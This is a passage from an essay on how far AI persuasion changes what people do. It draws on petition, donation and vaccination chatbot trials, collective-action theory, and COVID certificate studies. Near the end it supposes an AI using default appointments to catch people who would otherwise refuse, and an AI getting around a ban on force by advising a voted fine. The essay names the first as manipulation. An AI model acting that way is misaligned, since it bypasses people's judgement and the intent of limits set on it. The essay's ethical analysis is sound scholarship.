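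Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed attitudes and how much it changed conduct. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With only eight strategies, 0.18 is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. We therefore can't assume that the version that changes attitudes most will also get the most people to act. These correlations are across versions of the AI, not individuals, so they don't show that people act regardless of their beliefs.

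The AI also changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and conduct mainly among those who already had. A woman who has always disliked pig crates may sign because she was finally asked, while a man who sees nothing wrong with them may become less sure of his view but is still unlikely to sign. The large effects on signing are therefore weaker evidence about sceptics than they seem.

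Hackenburg and colleagues ended their contest between AI and human experts with a test of conduct too. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. A canvasser or an AI then talked with people who could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI, which relied on facts about what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21.3p compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. But the canvassers had to type, and much of their skill may lie in speaking to people face to face.

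About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers. By then, though, the charity had received the first donations.

### From intention to vaccination

Signing a petition takes a minute, and the AI asked for the signature while people were still at their screens. Most important advice takes longer to follow. In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Psychologists call this difference the intention–behaviour gap.

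Vaccination is a good test of whether an AI can get people to act on a changed mind, and three trials have used chatbots to promote it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and Britain. Their children were old enough for the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, but as far as the parents knew hadn't had it. Some parents talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes, some read official health material for at least as long, and some got neither. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave parents of Chinese schoolgirls two weeks' access to a chatbot that drew on a database checked by health experts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot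 to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, offered people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong four monthly chatbot sessions about a vaccine that helps prevent pneumonia.

| Trial | Comparison group | Effect on willingness | Effect on vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Canada and Britain, 1,297 parents | Nothing, or official material | Rose at first, but no detectable effect after 45 days | None detected |
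| China, 2,671 parents | Usual care | None detected | 7.1% had a vaccination or an appointment, against 1.8% |
| Hong Kong, 374 older adults | Standard videos | 45% still had no plans for the vaccine a year later, against 51% | 29.4% had the vaccine, against 18.7% |

In the first trial, the more successful of two chatbots raised parents' intentions by 0.48 standard deviations, while the official material raised them by 0.53. After 45 days, only the official material still had a detectable effect. Most AI persuasion experiments would have missed this because they compare a chatbot with a neutral chat. The trial's senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test".

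In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents opened the survey but left before saying whether they now intended to vaccinate, compared with 20 in the other two groups, which were the same size.

The trial could easily have missed a useful effect on vaccination itself. Only 82 parents across all four groups reported that their child had received the vaccine by day 45. By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a gap of about five percentage points between two of the groups, about as large as the whole effect in the Chinese trial. Sehgal and colleagues also note that 45 days may be too short to arrange an appointment.

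In China, the chatbot made parents no more willing to vaccinate their daughters, but more of them took steps towards doing so. Nearly half of the parents who were offered it consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. About 70% of parents were already willing, but few had acted. In the comparison group, 937 parents said they were willing at the end of the two weeks, but only 25 had arranged or completed a vaccination. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents to act, much as the AI in the petition experiments mostly prompted action from existing supporters.

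Even so, only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine by the end, against one in the comparison group. The rest of the difference between the groups was in appointments, which the parents reported themselves. Families had to pay between $48 and $183 a dose, and the vaccine most of them preferred was so scarce that they might have to wait more than six months for it, even if they were convinced it was safe. The researchers also sent the chatbot group a reminder every four days, which may explain some of the effect.

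The Hong Kong trial had the firmest measure of conduct, since everyone who reported having the vaccine sent in a receipt. It also used the least sophisticated chatbot, which chose each person's video by fixed rules and answered questions by matching keywords to prepared replies. When people said they were ready, it listed nearby hospitals that offered the free vaccine and asked them to choose when and where they would go. Wang and colleagues tested all these features together, so we can't tell how much the planning contributed. But the trial suggests that an AI can change what people do without being an expert debater, provided that the action is free and the AI makes the next step easy.

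The reluctant heart patient faces a much harder step. Sehgal and colleagues cite an experiment on bowel cancer screening in which a chatbot made people more willing to send in a stool sample but did not change their intention to have a colonoscopy. For an operation, the AI would have to change the intention of a patient deterred by costs and fear, and then get that patient to the hospital.

### Waiting for other people

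In these trials, people mostly stood to gain from following the advice themselves or from their children following it. Following other good advice means giving something up for a benefit that everyone shares. Suppose an AI rightly advises a town of 1,000 households to save water in a drought. Each household that saves water takes on £10 worth of trouble and brings the town £50 of benefit, or 5p per household. If everyone saves, each household gets £50 of benefit for £10 of trouble. But a household that stops saving while the others continue avoids the £10 of trouble and loses only 5p of benefit.

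Economists call this free riding. The household can accept a sound argument that the town should save water and still not save, because the argument doesn't show that this household would be better off saving. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that rational, self-interested people in a large group won't act in their common interest unless somebody compels them or gives them a separate benefit for taking part. The AI could add a moral premise, such as that it is unfair to leave the work to others, but this persuades only people who care about fairness.

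Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who keeps his side of an agreement first has no assurance that the other person will follow, since words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed without fear of some power. He concluded that people need a ruler who can punish them. This lack of assurance can be a problem even among people who would gladly do their share if they could count on everyone else.

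Many people seem to cooperate more when others do. In an experiment published in 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked people how much they would pay into a common fund, depending on what the others paid. About half would give more if the others gave more, while about a third would give nothing regardless of what the others gave.

When people wait for each other to act, a tiny difference between two groups can produce opposite results. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before he will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The first person acts alone, which is enough for the second to join, then the third, and eventually all 100 act.

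If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would act but nobody would go second, so the total would stay at one. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. If these were two neighbourhoods in the drought, and everyone in both agreed with the AI, they would look almost identical in a survey, even though only the first neighbourhood would save water.

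This can also help the AI. In the second neighbourhood, it could get 99 more people to act by persuading one of the two people with a threshold of 2 to go second, if it knew who they were. Or it could ask everyone to promise to save water on condition that the other 99 do. All 100 could agree, since nobody's threshold is higher than 99, and they could start on the same day. That would take some organising but no force. They would still have to trust each other to keep the promise, which was Hobbes's worry. The plan would also fail if it included a single person who would not save water even if everyone else did.

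### How many people have to comply

Such refusals matter more for some tasks than for others. If a third of the town ignores the drought, the rest can still save two-thirds of the water that full cooperation would have saved. A referendum needs only a majority. But in a dry forest, one camper who ignores a ban on campfires can start a wildfire.

Vaccination stops measles from spreading only if nearly everyone takes part. If nobody were immune, one infected person would typically infect 12 to 18 others. An outbreak shrinks only if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Using the figure of 12, more than 11 people in every 12 must be immune, or about 92%. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of the people who have them, so about 95% of the population needs both doses (0.92 ÷ 0.97).

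Suppose 90% of children in a country have had the vaccine, and an AI talks to the parents of the rest. If it won over 48% of them, as it did with opponents of a policy in the contest with human experts, and all of those parents acted, coverage would rise to 94.8%. If only half of them acted, it would reach 92.4%. Both estimates are generous, because parents who have already refused a vaccine probably hold firmer views than people who dislike a policy, and some wouldn't talk to the AI at all. Refusers also tend to live near each other, so a town can have an outbreak even when national coverage looks safe.

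### What compulsion achieved

In the summer of 2021, France, Germany and Italy announced that people would need a COVID certificate, showing vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test, to enter places such as restaurants and bars. In *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022) used a model of how new products and ideas spread to estimate how many people would have had a first dose without this rule. They compared their results with those of Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer, and of Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues, who used other methods and shorter periods.

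| Estimated increase in vaccination (percentage points of the population) | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliu-Barton and colleagues | 13.0 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Mills and Rüttenauer | 12.8 | 2.5, which could be chance | 6.6 |
| Karaivanov and colleagues | 8 | 4.7 | 12.1 |

By the end of the year, 78.2% of the French population had received a first dose, compared with an estimated 65.2% without certificates. If that estimate is right, certificates led more than a third of the people who would otherwise have remained unvaccinated to get a first dose. Oliu-Barton and colleagues caution that their method can't directly establish cause, but the three teams broadly agree that the effect in France was large.

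No chatbot has yet changed conduct on the scale that vaccine certificates did. One reason is that people can close a chat window but can't avoid a rule that applies at every café. The rule also gave people who had been meaning to get vaccinated a reason to go that week. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* describes a French survey in which 36% of respondents gave the certificate as their reason for getting vaccinated and 23% said it made no difference.

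Honest information can change conduct as well. *Lessons from COVID-19 for behavioural and communication interventions to enhance vaccine uptake* describes a Czech study in which telling people about the scientific consensus on vaccination raised the share who got vaccinated. This is encouraging for the AI because the study involved no penalty and the information affected what people did, not only what they said they intended to do.

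Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung (2023), in *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, reviewed research on mandates, vaccine passports and payments. They found little sign that these policies reduced vaccination across whole populations, as they might if compulsion made people more resistant, but the policies failed to sway people who were strongly hesitant. So compulsion, like the AI in the petition experiments, works best on people who are already close to acting.

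Evidence from several countries suggests that compulsion also divides people. *Unravelling COVID-19 vaccination attributes worldwide* cites a British study which found that vaccine passports polarised people's intentions. *Correlates of COVID-19 vaccination intentions and opinions about mandates* describes a South African survey in which 64% of those who said they would definitely refuse the vaccine had no trust at all in the government's information about COVID-19, and only 9% supported a mandate. *Political polarization may affect attitudes towards vaccination* recounts how passes in Slovenia led to mass protests before the Constitutional Court overturned them in April 2022.

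It is less clear whether compulsion destroys trust or mostly angers people who had little to begin with. The South African survey shows that distrust and opposition to mandates are correlated, but not which causes the other. *Delay discounting predicts COVID-19 vaccine booster willingness* suggests that people who feel forced may trust the government less and refuse later doses, though it presents this as a possibility that needs long-term research. If it is right, a mandate that gets people to take a first dose this year could lead them to refuse several later ones. People would probably also lose trust in an AI they associated with the mandate, and it might then have more trouble persuading them of anything else.

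### Between persuasion and force

Payments can motivate people to get vaccinated even if they reject every argument for the vaccine. They are also one form of the separate benefit that Olson thought large groups need. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung list mixed results. A guaranteed payment in Sweden raised first-dose vaccination by about 5% relative to people who weren't offered one, but payments had no clear effect in an American experiment. Studies of vaccine lotteries in the US found anything from no effect to a substantial rise in vaccination.

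A payment isn't force under the definition used here, because someone who turns it down suffers no penalty. But the line between a reward and a penalty depends on what people would otherwise have had. Letting people into a café with a certificate looks like a reward if the epidemic would otherwise have closed the café to everyone, but like a penalty if they could go in without one last week. Oliu-Barton and colleagues stress the benefits that certificates offer, while a man without one may reasonably say that the government is punishing him. Accepting a negative test instead reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it.

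Defaults work by changing what happens to people who do nothing. In 2010, Gretchen Chapman and colleagues reported an experiment with university employees who could get a free flu vaccine. Some received an email with an appointment they could cancel or miss, while others received a link for making one. In the first group 45% got the vaccine, compared with 33% in the second. The increase didn't depend on a better argument, and employees could refuse without penalty.

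A default vaccine appointment helps people who want the vaccine but never arrange it. It is harder to justify for a sceptic, who may comply only because he didn't read the email about it. An AI would be manipulating people if it used defaults to catch those who would refuse if they noticed, because it would be bypassing their judgement. It could avoid this by telling everyone what it had arranged, why, and how to cancel.

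People can also agree to rules that bind them. In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose repeatedly between two groups that paid into a common fund. Only one group let its members spend money to punish or reward each other. At first, only about a third of people chose that group. By the end, after seeing free riding ruin the other group's fund, more than nine in ten had joined it. They had learned from experience what Hobbes and Olson had argued, and accepting penalties gave each of them some assurance that the others would contribute.

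An AI could argue for a rule of this kind. Saving enough water in the drought would take nearly everyone's cooperation, but the AI would only have to persuade a majority to vote for a fine on waste. Some of the others would probably obey because they thought the vote was fair.

The fine is still force, and it falls on those who voted against it as well as those who supported it. The AI hasn't threatened anyone itself, but it has advised the town to, and it may have known that its arguments would never convince the people who now face the fine. If a ban on force is meant to protect each person from coercion, the AI has found a way around it. But if the aim is to leave decisions to humans, an open vote that the town can later reverse respects the ban better than a default that nobody notices.
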